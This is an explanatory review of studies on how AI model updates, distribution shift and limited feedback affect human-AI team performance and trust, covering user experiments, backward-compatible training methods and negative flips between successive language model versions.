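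In the example, 75 rounds are also too few for the player to recover her losses from such an update. She loses $3.00 per 100 rounds while she relearns and gains $0.20 per 100 rounds afterwards, so by the break-even formula the update must stay in place 16 times as long as relearning takes. To break even within 75 rounds, she would have to relearn the boundary in fewer than five rounds, during which Marvin makes less than one error on average. The incompatible boundaries in the experiment may have overlapped with the old ones, which would make the loss smaller. Even so, the result reflects losses during the transition and does not show whether an incompatible update is worse in the long run.

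### Did the incompatible group recover?

Bansal and colleagues describe four stages in their graph: players learn the original boundary, performance stabilises, the update disrupts it, and performance "stabilizes again". This suggests that the disruption was temporary, but the group may not have caught up, because performance can also stabilise at a lower level. The team's summary for a wider audience, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), mentions only that performance deteriorated after the update.

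Full recovery would have been difficult in the time available. Marvin was 85% accurate, so a player would see about 11 errors in the last 75 rounds and would have to infer a three-feature rule from them. Computing an object also earns nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so a player could not learn from the score alone that Marvin had improved on blue squares. New errors, by contrast, cost the player 16 cents each and are easy to notice.

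### How strong the evidence is

All three groups received an update, so the graph's dashed line for "no update" seems to be a projection from the first 75 rounds rather than data from a fourth group. The claim that a better model can be worse than no update at all depends on this line, though the comparison between compatible and incompatible updates does not. A flat projection understates the harm if players would have kept improving with the old Marvin, and overstates it if they would have grown tired or careless.

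The groups may also have been small. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers per condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, which left about 19 per condition. This rule also removes people who tried but learned slowly, because it uses the same score that the experiment measures. If the researchers applied it to the update study, they probably excluded some of the players whom the update hurt most.

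Because the task is abstract, nobody can become an expert at spotting defective boxes, so differences in skill cannot explain the results. But a doctor can notice that a recommendation looks wrong for a particular patient, which a CAJA player cannot do, so doctors might catch some new errors sooner. However, doctors often don't learn how their decisions turned out, as CAJA players did after every round, so they may take much longer to discover that a model has changed.

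The experiment provides good evidence that changing which cases a model gets wrong can harm a team for a while. It does not provide a reliable estimate of how large the loss would be in a real job or how long it would last. Direct replications are hard to find, and later experiments have mostly varied other factors.

### Changing only the explanations

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, kept the AI's recommendations the same for everyone and changed the explanations. Their participants, also Mechanical Turk workers, made 30 predictions in two phases of 15. For each one, they first predicted on their own, then saw the AI's prediction with the two features that had contributed most to it, and then made a final choice. Between the phases, the researchers told them the AI was being updated and had them wait for the update to finish.

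In the second phase, one group saw the explanations the old model would have given. About half the features in the second group's explanations were new, and nearly all of them were new in the third group's. All three groups saw the same cases and predictions.

The researchers ran this design three times. In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most knew little about. In the other two, participants judged whether borrowers would repay their loans. A pilot study with 184 people had shown which features people considered relevant (income, credit score and loan size) and which they did not (such as the borrower's state or the month of the loan). In one loan experiment, with 394 people, the explanations began with irrelevant features and the update introduced relevant ones. In the other, with 412 people, the order was reversed.

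None of the experiments showed a reliable change in how often people's final predictions matched the AI's. In the mushroom task, trust and satisfaction did not change reliably either. In the loan tasks, both rose when the explanations became more sensible and fell when the explanations became less sensible. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between the group whose explanations changed most and the group whose explanations stayed the same, with 95% intervals in brackets.

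| Change in explanations | Measure | All participants | Participants who had learned the old explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensible | Trust | +0.266 (−0.004 to 0.530) | +0.523 (0.066 to 0.965) |
| More sensible | Satisfaction | +0.378 (0.124 to 0.631) | +0.685 (0.215 to 1.140) |
| Less sensible | Trust | −0.203 (−0.412 to 0.015) | −0.521 (−0.901 to −0.103) |
| Less sensible | Satisfaction | −0.385 (−0.598 to −0.169) | −0.608 (−0.978 to −0.200) |

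The effects on satisfaction are clear. Those on trust are less certain, since both intervals for all participants just include zero. The effects are larger in the last column, which covers people who correctly answered three questions about the old model's explanations and so had probably formed a mental model that the update could upset. Only 98, 112 and 120 people did so in the three experiments, less than 30% each time, even though Wang and Yin chose cases that repeated the same three patterns.

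People also tended to think that the model had become more accurate when its explanations seemed to have changed more. This finding comes from a statistical analysis of how participants' ratings were related, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect any update to be an improvement and take a bigger change as a sign of a bigger improvement. If so, users may welcome an update for reasons unrelated to its quality.

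Explanations may still affect adoption, even though Wang and Yin found no reliable change in it. They counted every final prediction that matched the AI's as adoption, whether or not the person had switched to it. A measure based on how often people switched from their first prediction to the AI's gave similar but not identical results (correlations of 0.63 to 0.69). Wang and Yin argue that subtler changes than theirs are unlikely to affect adoption, because theirs were unusually conspicuous. That is plausible for similar tasks, but they caution against applying their results to experts or to high-stakes decisions.

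### Why the two studies do not conflict

One study found that an update harmed performance and the other found no change in behaviour, but the two studies changed different things. Bansal and colleagues changed where the AI made errors, so players who kept habits suited to the old model lost money. In Wang and Yin's experiments, the error boundary in the second phase was the same for all groups, so new explanations could affect the team only by changing how people used the AI's advice. There was no reliable sign that they did.

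The studies also concern different kinds of mental model. CAJA players learned when the AI errs, with feedback after every decision. Wang and Yin's participants learned how the AI seemed to reason, but they had little opportunity to learn when it errs because nobody told them whether their predictions or the AI's were right.

The results suggest that people's opinion of an updated model is a poor guide to whether the update has disrupted their work. Their satisfaction can rise or fall without any change in how they use the advice. Using it as before causes losses when the updated model makes errors on different cases. Real updates often change answers and explanations at once. A sensible-looking explanation might then make a new error harder to spot, but neither study tested this.

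### Changes that nobody announces

Wang and Yin told participants about the update, whereas *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice a change without being told. In the experiment, 252 people tried to identify the subjects of American Civil War photographs using a face-recognition model, which returned a ranked list of similar faces. Each person completed eight searches, and for each search the system picked at random between two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021.

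The newer model found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one, and returned an average of 20 results instead of 378. After every search except the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They could see the number of results for both searches side by side.

Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When the model had changed, they noticed in 56.98% of cases. When it had not, they recognised this in only 38.38% of cases and wrongly reported a change in about 62%. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at noticing changes than continuity. A simpler reading is that people tended to report a change whether or not there was one, and did so slightly more often when there was none. Each search usually involved a new photograph, so the results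 would have looked different even with the same model.

Participants nevertheless rated the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. They could judge the quality of a set of results but not whether a difference came from the model or the case. Such a user may attribute a new kind of error to a difficult case and keep her old habits. However, the experiment switched models at random, unlike a normal update. Few people could have formed a firm mental model of either system in eight searches, and a user with a year's experience might notice more.

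### Successive versions of a language model

Few experiments have had the same people work with one version of a language model and then with its successor. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a diary study of ten people who used several AI models, lasted only four days and leaves their responses to major releases for future research. The closest evidence comes from records of chatbot conversations.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) follows 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing of requests hardly varied in their last sessions with GPT-3.5. After the switch it varied significantly more, by about as much as when a typical user first starts exploring a chatbot. This would be expected if people reconsider their mental model of the AI when they know it is new. But the users chose when to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of work to do, and varied phrasing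 does not show whether their work got better or worse.

Other records suggest that individual habits are hard to change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that individual users change little over time and that much of the apparent change in a chatbot's user population comes from new users who behave differently. Among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, message complexity rose by 6–10% and task completion by at most 2%. The two findings are compatible if people settle into habits with one model and explore again only when they switch to another. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to keep the old version or move to the new one.

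In such an experiment, a better model may encourage people to ask for harder things, because chatbot users choose what to ask. CAJA avoided this problem because its players had to label whatever object came next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 100 users per model, all of whom first ask for a routine email. Users who get an unusable draft leave, those who get an adequate one make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult.

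| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests (routine / difficult) | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Usable drafts, second request | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of both requests | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of request, but its success rate is lower because its users attempt harder work. If the researchers gave both models the same requests, the new one would have the higher success rate. In the team-accuracy formula, the update has changed p, the mix of cases, as well as a.

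Old habits can also hide an improvement. Users who learned not to ask the old model for difficult things may not discover that the new one can do them, and a short experiment would then miss the gain. Discarding the first few sessions, a common way to exclude novelty effects, does not solve the problem, because it gives more weight to later sessions, when the two groups may be doing quite different work. Li therefore recommends reporting which tasks people attempted and how well the model did on each kind, along with the overall success rate.

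## Experiments on unfamiliar inputs and on how users revise their beliefs

A user's mental model of an AI can also fail when the AI hasn't changed. The inputs may shift to cases the AI doesn't handle well, or the user may draw the wrong conclusions from the cases she has seen. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems in separate experiments.

### Three tasks with cases the AI had not trained on

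Most experiments on AI advice test the model on cases drawn at random from the same data that it was trained on, which shows it at its best. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained each model on only part of a dataset and then gave people cases from both parts. The technical terms are "in-distribution" for cases like the training data and "out-of-distribution" for the rest; "familiar" and "unfamiliar" will do here. There were three tasks:

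- **Pretrial release.** Participants predicted whether a released defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial. The model had trained on defendants aged 25 and over, so younger ones were unfamiliar.
- **Reoffending.** Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The model had trained on people aged 26 and over.
- **Professions.** Participants read a short online biography and chose one of five professions. The model had trained on biographies of at least 281 characters.

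This is an extreme form of covariate shift, since the models had seen no young defendants and no very short biographies at all.

For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups of 216. One group worked without AI. The other five first studied a few examples with the AI's predictions and explanations, and three of these groups also saw its predictions while they worked on the test cases. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows the accuracy of the AI alone and of the group that worked without it.

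| Task | Familiar: person | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: person | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two tasks. The AI scored 7.5 to 13.4 points lower on unfamiliar cases. People scored about five points lower on young defendants but about five points higher on short biographies. The AI's drops don't show how much it would lose in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose age and length limits, and a sample of test cases, that made the drops large.

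On familiar cases, the human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone in every group and every task. On unfamiliar cases, they still did worse at recognising professions, but there was no reliable difference in the two tasks about defendants. The gap between the teams and the AI was smaller on unfamiliar cases in almost every group.

A narrower gap does not mean the teams improved. In the pretrial task, accuracy was significantly lower on unfamiliar cases in all groups but one. In the other two tasks, the groups with AI help were about equally accurate on both kinds of case. In the reoffending task, the AI's accuracy fell by 9.4 points on unfamiliar cases, but the teams' accuracy did not reliably fall, mainly because the AI had helped them so little on familiar cases.

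### Did people notice the shift?

In both defendant tasks, people matched the AI's answers roughly ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. In the pretrial task, they were also less likely to match its answers when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised that the AI was more likely to be wrong about young defendants.

Much of the drop in agreement on unfamiliar defendants may instead mean that people and the model judge young defendants differently. The group without AI never saw a prediction, so they cannot have been reacting to bad advice, yet their answers also matched the AI's less often on these defendants. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that saw predictions during the test showed no significant drop in agreement.

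With biographies, people agreed with the AI slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases, although it was less accurate there. Liu and colleagues think people turned to the AI because the short texts gave them too little information. The groups that saw the AI's predictions also gave the same wrong answers as the AI more often than the groups that did not.

The experiment therefore offers little sign that people detect a shift unaided, but it gave them little chance to do so. The median participant finished in under ten minutes, and a lay person who predicts pretrial behaviour with 61% accuracy knows little that would help them check an AI. A judge might notice sooner that a model's predictions are poor for young defendants.

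### Explanations that users can explore

Besides reading the AI's explanation, some participants could change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Liu and colleagues hoped this would help people catch the AI's mistakes.

Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate than fixed explanations did, or less likely to accept wrong predictions. In the defendant tasks, participants who had interactive explanations nevertheless found the AI's help more useful. They took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the other groups.

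Participants' answers to a final survey suggest one reason for the lack of improvement. In the pretrial task, people with interactive explanations more often named age and type of offence among the features that had influenced them most, and less often named prior convictions, which predict the outcome better. In the reoffending task, they more often named race and sex. Race correlates with the recorded outcome in those data, so relying on it was not always a statistical mistake, but Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations may reinforce existing biases.

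This kind of exploration also can't show users everything about a shift. The model returns a prediction for a 19-year-old just as it does for a 40-year-old, so a user who changes the age can't tell from the new prediction that the training data included nobody that young.

### When a warning would help

Liu and colleagues suggest telling users how similar each case is to the training data. In related work, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on a model when they know about a shift, in *You'd Better Stop!*. *Warnings and Endorsements* concerns collaboration with an AI on outliers, cases far from the rest of the data.

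A warning can lower reliance without improving decisions. Suppose it reduces reliance on the flagged cases from r to s. By the formula for team accuracy, accuracy on those cases then changes by

**(r − s) × (h − a),**

where h is the user's own accuracy and a is the AI's. The warning helps only if the user is better than the AI on the cases it flags. It is not enough that the AI is worse there than it is elsewhere.

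The next table uses the accuracies from Liu and colleagues' experiment to compare the effects of two hypothetical messages. The first is a warning that cuts reliance on the AI in unfamiliar cases from 60% to 20%, and the second raises reliance in familiar cases from 20% to 60%.

| Task | Warning on unfamiliar cases | Encouragement on familiar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | +0.4 points | +3.0 points |
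| Reoffending | −0.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Professions | −3.3 points | +8.2 points |

The reliance figures are hypothetical, but the direction of each effect does not depend on them. The AI got worse on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, yet a warning would have had almost no effect on the defendant tasks and would have done harm with biographies. In the experiment, people who saw the AI's predictions on short biographies were generally more accurate than people who did not, which supports the finding of harm. Encouraging these participants to follow the AI on familiar cases would have helped more.

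The calculation could give the opposite result for a specialist who remains accurate on unusual cases. The formula also leaves out that a warning could lead the user to examine the case more closely instead of just trusting the AI less, which could help even where the AI is more accurate than the user.

### Judging an AI without feedback

A user who gets no warning has to rely on experience, which is hard to interpret if she rarely learns the right answer. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people in this situation judge an AI by how often it agrees with them.

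Their participants, again from Mechanical Turk, read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They answered once on their own, saw the model's prediction, and gave a final answer. In the first experiment, 301 people did this for 20 cases that most people feel confident about, according to a pilot study, and then for ten that most people feel unsure about. Nobody learned whether any answer was right.

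The researchers constructed three models that were all right on 14 of the first 20 cases but agreed with the majority's answer to different degrees. This was possible because the majority was confidently wrong on 6 of them:

| Model | Right where most people are right (14 cases) | Right where most people are wrong (6 cases) | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 14 | 0 | 100% |
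| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 70% |
| Low agreement | 8 | 6 | 40% |

All three models gave identical predictions on the last ten cases, but people followed the high-agreement model more often than the low-agreement one. When their first answer differed from the model's, the difference in how often they switched was about half a standard deviation. They also thought the high-agreement model was more accurate, competent and reliable, and they relied on it more whether it was right or wrong.

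People can reasonably judge a model's accuracy by how often they agree with it, provided the model doesn't share their errors. If a person is right 90% of the time on questions with two answers, and her errors are independent of the model's, she will agree with a model that is 70% accurate on 66% of cases and with one that is 90% accurate on 82%. In this experiment, people trusted the low-agreement model least, although it was potentially the best partner. It was right on all six cases that most people got wrong, and most people could have caught its six errors.

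The same habit could distort a user's view of an update. If a new version corrects mistakes that she also makes, it will contradict her on cases where she feels sure, and she may conclude that it has got worse. If it starts making the same mistakes as she does, it will seem to have improved. Lu and Yin did not change the model during their experiments, so this remains a prediction.

### What a single accuracy figure changes

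In the second experiment, 466 people went through the same procedure, but after the first 20 cases the researchers told them how accurate the model had been on those cases, which was 50% for some models and 80% for others. Once people knew this, they relied more on the more accurate models, and how often a model had agreed with them no longer had a reliable effect.

If anything, people who learned that their model was 80% accurate seemed to rely on it slightly less when it had agreed with them more, though this difference was not statistically significant. Lu and Yin offer the plausible explanation that people can also use the model's accuracy to judge their own. Someone who disagreed with the model on 10 of 20 cases, and then learns that it was right on 16, can work out that she was right on at most 14. Someone who disagreed with it on only 4 may have been right every time.

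An overall figure can therefore correct a false impression quickly, but users cannot learn from it where the model errs. When people in this experiment disagreed with the model, they had no way to find out whether it was wrong.

The third experiment, with 402 people, tested whether people's confidence when they agree or disagree with the model affects how much they rely on it. Disagreeing with the model on cases where they felt confident lowered people's reliance, but only among those whose agreement with it had also come mostly on such cases. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on 8 or fewer of the first 12 cases. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because choosing participants by what they did during the experiment can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

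### Learning with full feedback

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave participants as much feedback as possible. They recruited US adults through Prolific and kept 240 of 293 submissions after checks on comprehension and cheating. Each person worked on ten questions in each of three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right on 30% of questions about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Task order varied.

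For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and the AI's answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers needed a standard of comparison to judge whether people learned too slowly from this feedback.

### The Bayesian benchmark in numbers

Bayes' rule specifies how much a new observation should change a belief. The change depends on how firmly the person held the belief to begin with, which the researchers expressed as a number of imaginary past cases, S. If someone starts with belief b and then sees the AI give c right and f wrong answers, her belief should become

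**(S × b + c) ÷ (S + c + f).**

Suppose a user starts the grammar task believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as strongly as if she had already seen 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones. If the AI gets the first question wrong, her belief should fall to 7/11, or 64%. If it gets 3 of the 10 questions right, she should finish at (7 + 3)/20, or 50%.

| | Start | After one wrong answer | After ten answers, three right |
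|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 70% | 64% | 50% |
| User who moves half as far | 70% | 67% | 60% |

The AI's true accuracy is 30%, but even a perfect Bayesian would overestimate it by 20 points after ten questions. Some of users' slowness to revise their beliefs in such an experiment therefore comes from having little evidence, rather than from failing to use it.

To find S, Biswas and colleagues asked people before each task what they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. The gap between the two beliefs should be 1/(S + 1). The user above would say 73% and 64%, a gap of one eleventh, which gives S = 10. The benchmark therefore depends on people's forecasts of how much they would learn. Many people gave forecasts that made no sense, such as a higher belief after a wrong answer, and the researchers either left them out or assumed a standard value of S.

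### How far beliefs moved and what they carried over

People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. The estimated revision was 0.52 of the full step among people with usable forecasts, and between 0.47 and 0.49 with other ways of handling the forecasts.

People also partly carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If someone finished one task with a belief 10 points higher, she began the next with one about 3 points higher, even though the tasks had little in common. Part of this link could arise because some people are more optimistic about AI in general, which the statistical model tries to allow for. The random order of the tasks provides a check. When the researchers left out people's stated beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted their starting belief in the next one.

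A person may reasonably expect an assistant that is good at one thing to be good at another, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating a complete reset as the rational response. In their study that expectation was misleading, and it could also mislead users after an update that improves a system at some tasks and worsens it at others.

People's beliefs about the AI affected whether they relied on it. Other things being equal, the odds that they let the AI answer were about 21% higher when their belief in the AI's ability was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in their own ability was 10 points higher. Since beliefs lag behind the evidence, reliance on the AI probably does too.

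### Small steps or no steps

If users revise their beliefs by half as much as they should on average, they may all be making half the revision each time, or they may be making the full revision on some occasions and none on others. In August 2026, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same 7,200 answers in *The Belief Update Gate* to distinguish between these two explanations.

People did not change their stated belief after 67.3% of the questions. When they did change it, they moved it by an average of 0.95 of the benchmark step, compared with 0.49 across all answers. The overall average is low largely because it combines unchanged answers with changes of about the right size.

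The figure of 0.95 covers only the occasions on which a belief visibly changed, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn. This selection leaves out the smallest changes by design. A person whose belief drops from 70% to 68% may leave the slider where it is. Others may round their answers or tire of answering the same question 30 times. The researchers also note that an unchanged answer does not prove that the belief stayed the same.

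More than rounding seems to have been involved. People changed their answers more often when a result contradicted their beliefs, so they were paying some attention. But those who never changed their answers during a task had seen equally surprising results. Their stated beliefs were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task, while the others' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Literacy about AI, general trust in automation and confidence did not reliably predict who would never change their answers during a task.

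After an AI changes, a user who revises her beliefs in small steps would need to see more cases. A user who does not respond to individual results may not recover however many cases she sees, and might need a summary of recent performance or some other prompt to reconsider. Ten questions per task are too few to tell reliably which pattern a user follows. In simulations of people who never update, the study's method identified the right pattern only 60% of the time.

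### Long experience with an AI that then changes

The benchmark assumes that the AI's accuracy in a task is fixed, as it was in this experiment. If the AI may have changed, following the benchmark can be a mistake, because it gives an old observation the same weight as a new one.

A user might see an AI get 90 of 100 cases right before an update lowers its accuracy to 60%. If the AI then gets 12 of the next 20 cases right, her estimate of its accuracy should, by the formula, fall only to 102/120, or 85%. She would need 100 cases with the new version to reach 75%, halfway to the true accuracy. If she learned of the update and decided that her old experience was now worth only ten cases, the same 20 results would lower her estimate to (9 + 12)/30, or 70%.

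A participant who is new to an AI has no such history to overcome, so experiments that last minutes may underestimate how long an experienced user takes to notice a change. Sparse feedback at work adds to the delay. A user who learns the outcome of only one case in five has to work through 100 cases to collect those 20 results.

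## Comparing old and new models without users

Before releasing an update, developers can run the old and new models on cases with known answers and count the negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Some researchers divide that count by the total number of cases, and others divide it by the number the old model got right. The second figure is larger and equals 1 minus the compatibility score. For example, if the old model is right half the time and 10% of all cases are negative flips, the update loses 20% of the old model's correct answers.

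### Retraining on more data

In an early test, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, without trying to make them compatible. They did this with two types of model on three prediction tasks: whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Task | Type of model | Area under the ROC curve, old → new | Compatibility score |
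|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every new model did better on this measure than the model it replaced, but the new models got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right.

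The difference in training set size makes such low scores likely. What a model learns from 200 examples depends heavily on which 200 it gets, so some of its correct answers are due to luck. A model trained on 25 times as much data won't necessarily reproduce them. Adding one month of records to five years of them would probably change a hospital's model much less.

The score of 0.40 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its row. Each correct answer that the new model loses is one of its errors. If the old model was right about 70% of patients and the new one was wrong about 60% of those, the new one must have been wrong about at least 42% of all patients. That is a lot of errors for a model with an area of 0.77, and the workshop paper gives no accuracy figures that would explain it.

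Flips also occur when the data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but the two differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other loses 6.6% of the first copy's correct answers without improving overall accuracy. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022) reports the same pattern for models that predict outpatients' health. Repeated training on identical data changed the results for individual patients while overall performance held steady. A developer who wants to know how many flips an improvement caused therefore needs a baseline, such as the number of flips that retraining the old model produces.

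### Penalties for new errors

Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimise a loss, L, which measures how far its answers are from the right ones. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

**total loss = L + λ × D**

D penalises incompatibility, and λ sets how much that matters. They tried three versions of D:

- **New-error penalty.** For each training example that the old model got right, add the new model's loss on that example a second time.
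- **Imitation.** For every example, penalise the new model for departing from the old model's output.
- **Strict imitation.** Do the same, but only for examples that the old model got right.

The new-error penalty gave the best results on all three datasets. As λ rose, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but over the second half of the range each further gain reduced performance noticeably more. Plain imitation copies the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. Both kinds of imitation also copy its confidence, which is unreliable when the old model has learned from only 200 examples.

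Yan and colleagues reached a different conclusion with large image classifiers. Their method for positive-congruent training, focal distillation, is a form of imitation:

1. Run the old model on each training image and record its score for every possible label.
2. Train the new model as usual, with an added penalty for the distance between its scores and the recorded ones.
3. Give that penalty a basic weight on every image and an extra weight on images that the old model got right.

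The next table shows the results of replacing a model with another of the same design, trained on the same data. It gives flips as a share of all test images.

| Training method | ImageNet: errors | ImageNet: negative flips | iNaturalist: errors | iNaturalist: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% | 41.06% | 7.77% |
| New-error penalty | 29.34% | 5.72% | 45.47% | 11.07% |
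| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 41.78% | 2.71% |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% | 35.42% | 2.01% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on iNaturalist. The new-error penalty, which has the same form as the one that worked best for Bansal and colleagues, helped only slightly on ImageNet and made results worse on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues found it hard to give the old model's correct answers enough weight without making the new model memorise them.

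The two results are compatible if the right method depends on how the old model compares with the new one. In the image experiments the old model was as good as the new one, so imitating it did little harm. In the other experiments the old model was much weaker.

Ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks, did best. But both the old and the new model have to be ensembles, and on ImageNet each ensemble had about 16 times as many parameters as a single network. Yan and colleagues consider ensembles impractical for large-scale use.

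Each of these methods preserves only the property its penalty measures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that positive-congruent training was not designed to preserve robustness, so a new model may keep the old one's correct answers on ordinary inputs but be easier to fool with manipulated ones.

Developers can also adapt the loss to a particular user, so that compatibility counts most where it matters to that user. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users. These percentages describe the trade-off and can't be read as gains in accuracy. Like local compatibility, the method is hard to apply to a product with many users.

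### The GPT-4 study and prompts that stop working

People who use a language model through a provider's API cannot apply any of these methods, because the provider controls the training. They can change the prompt, but a prompt written for one version of the model may work badly with the next.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to the problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from a few months apart and found large differences on some tasks. Critics' main objection was that the study treated changed behaviour as lost ability. Those models are now several generations old, but the objection still matters for anyone who compares versions. If a new version starts putting formatting marks around its code, for example, a test that runs the output directly will fail even if the code itself is as good as before. Changed behaviour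 and lost ability both give a worse result to a person who keeps the old prompt, but if only the behaviour has changed, a new prompt may fix it. Ma, Yang and Kästner addressed the prompt problem in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, also in 2023, and called for a new approach to regression testing.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) allows a better test of the distinction because it tried two prompts on each model. The study had successive models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human assessors' grades. With the direct prompt, the model works through a list of criteria and gives a grade. With the rubric prompt, it rates how well the passage answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula converts the ratings into a grade. The table shows selected results for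 the direct prompt on two datasets.

| Update | Matches human grade, 2019 data | Matches human grade, 2020 data | Negative flips, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 59.5% → 48.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 23.0% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% | 5.7% |
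| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the flips as shares of the old model's correct grades, but they must be shares of all grades to be consistent with the accuracies. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on both datasets between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, so more than 20% of all grades must have gone from right to wrong. If the 28% were a share of only the old model's correct grades, it would be at most 17% of all grades. GPT-5 mini therefore got wrong roughly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right. Llama 3.1 got wrong more than a quarter of the grades that its predecessor had got right, although its accuracy was more than half again as high.

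With the rubric prompt, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than GPT-4o mini on both datasets (45.1% vs. 39.0%, and 51.4% vs. 50.4%). A model that had lost the ability to judge relevance should have done worse with both prompts, so it seems more likely that the direct prompt worked poorly with the new model. The rubric prompt was no safer in general, since its accuracy on the 2019 data fell from 48% with Qwen2.5-7B to 15% with Qwen3-8B, then rose to 56% with Qwen3.5-9B.

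The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the flips among the Gemini Flash models by cause. With the direct prompt, the most common problem (31%) was that the newer model gave too much weight to one keyword or detail. With the rubric, 18% of the flips came from grades that contradicted the model's sound reasoning, which again looks more like changed behaviour than lost ability. The classifier was one of the models under study, and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand.

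The study also counts any grade that differs from a single human grade as an error. If the human gave a 2 and the model's grade moves from 2 to 3, that is a flip, even if another assessor would have chosen 3. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost the same overall accuracy, which rules out chance as the cause of large changes in accuracy, but some individual grades may still vary from run to run.

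### Flips between open models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Each cell below gives the share of the old model's correctly answered questions that the new model got wrong. The change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is in brackets.

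| Update | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
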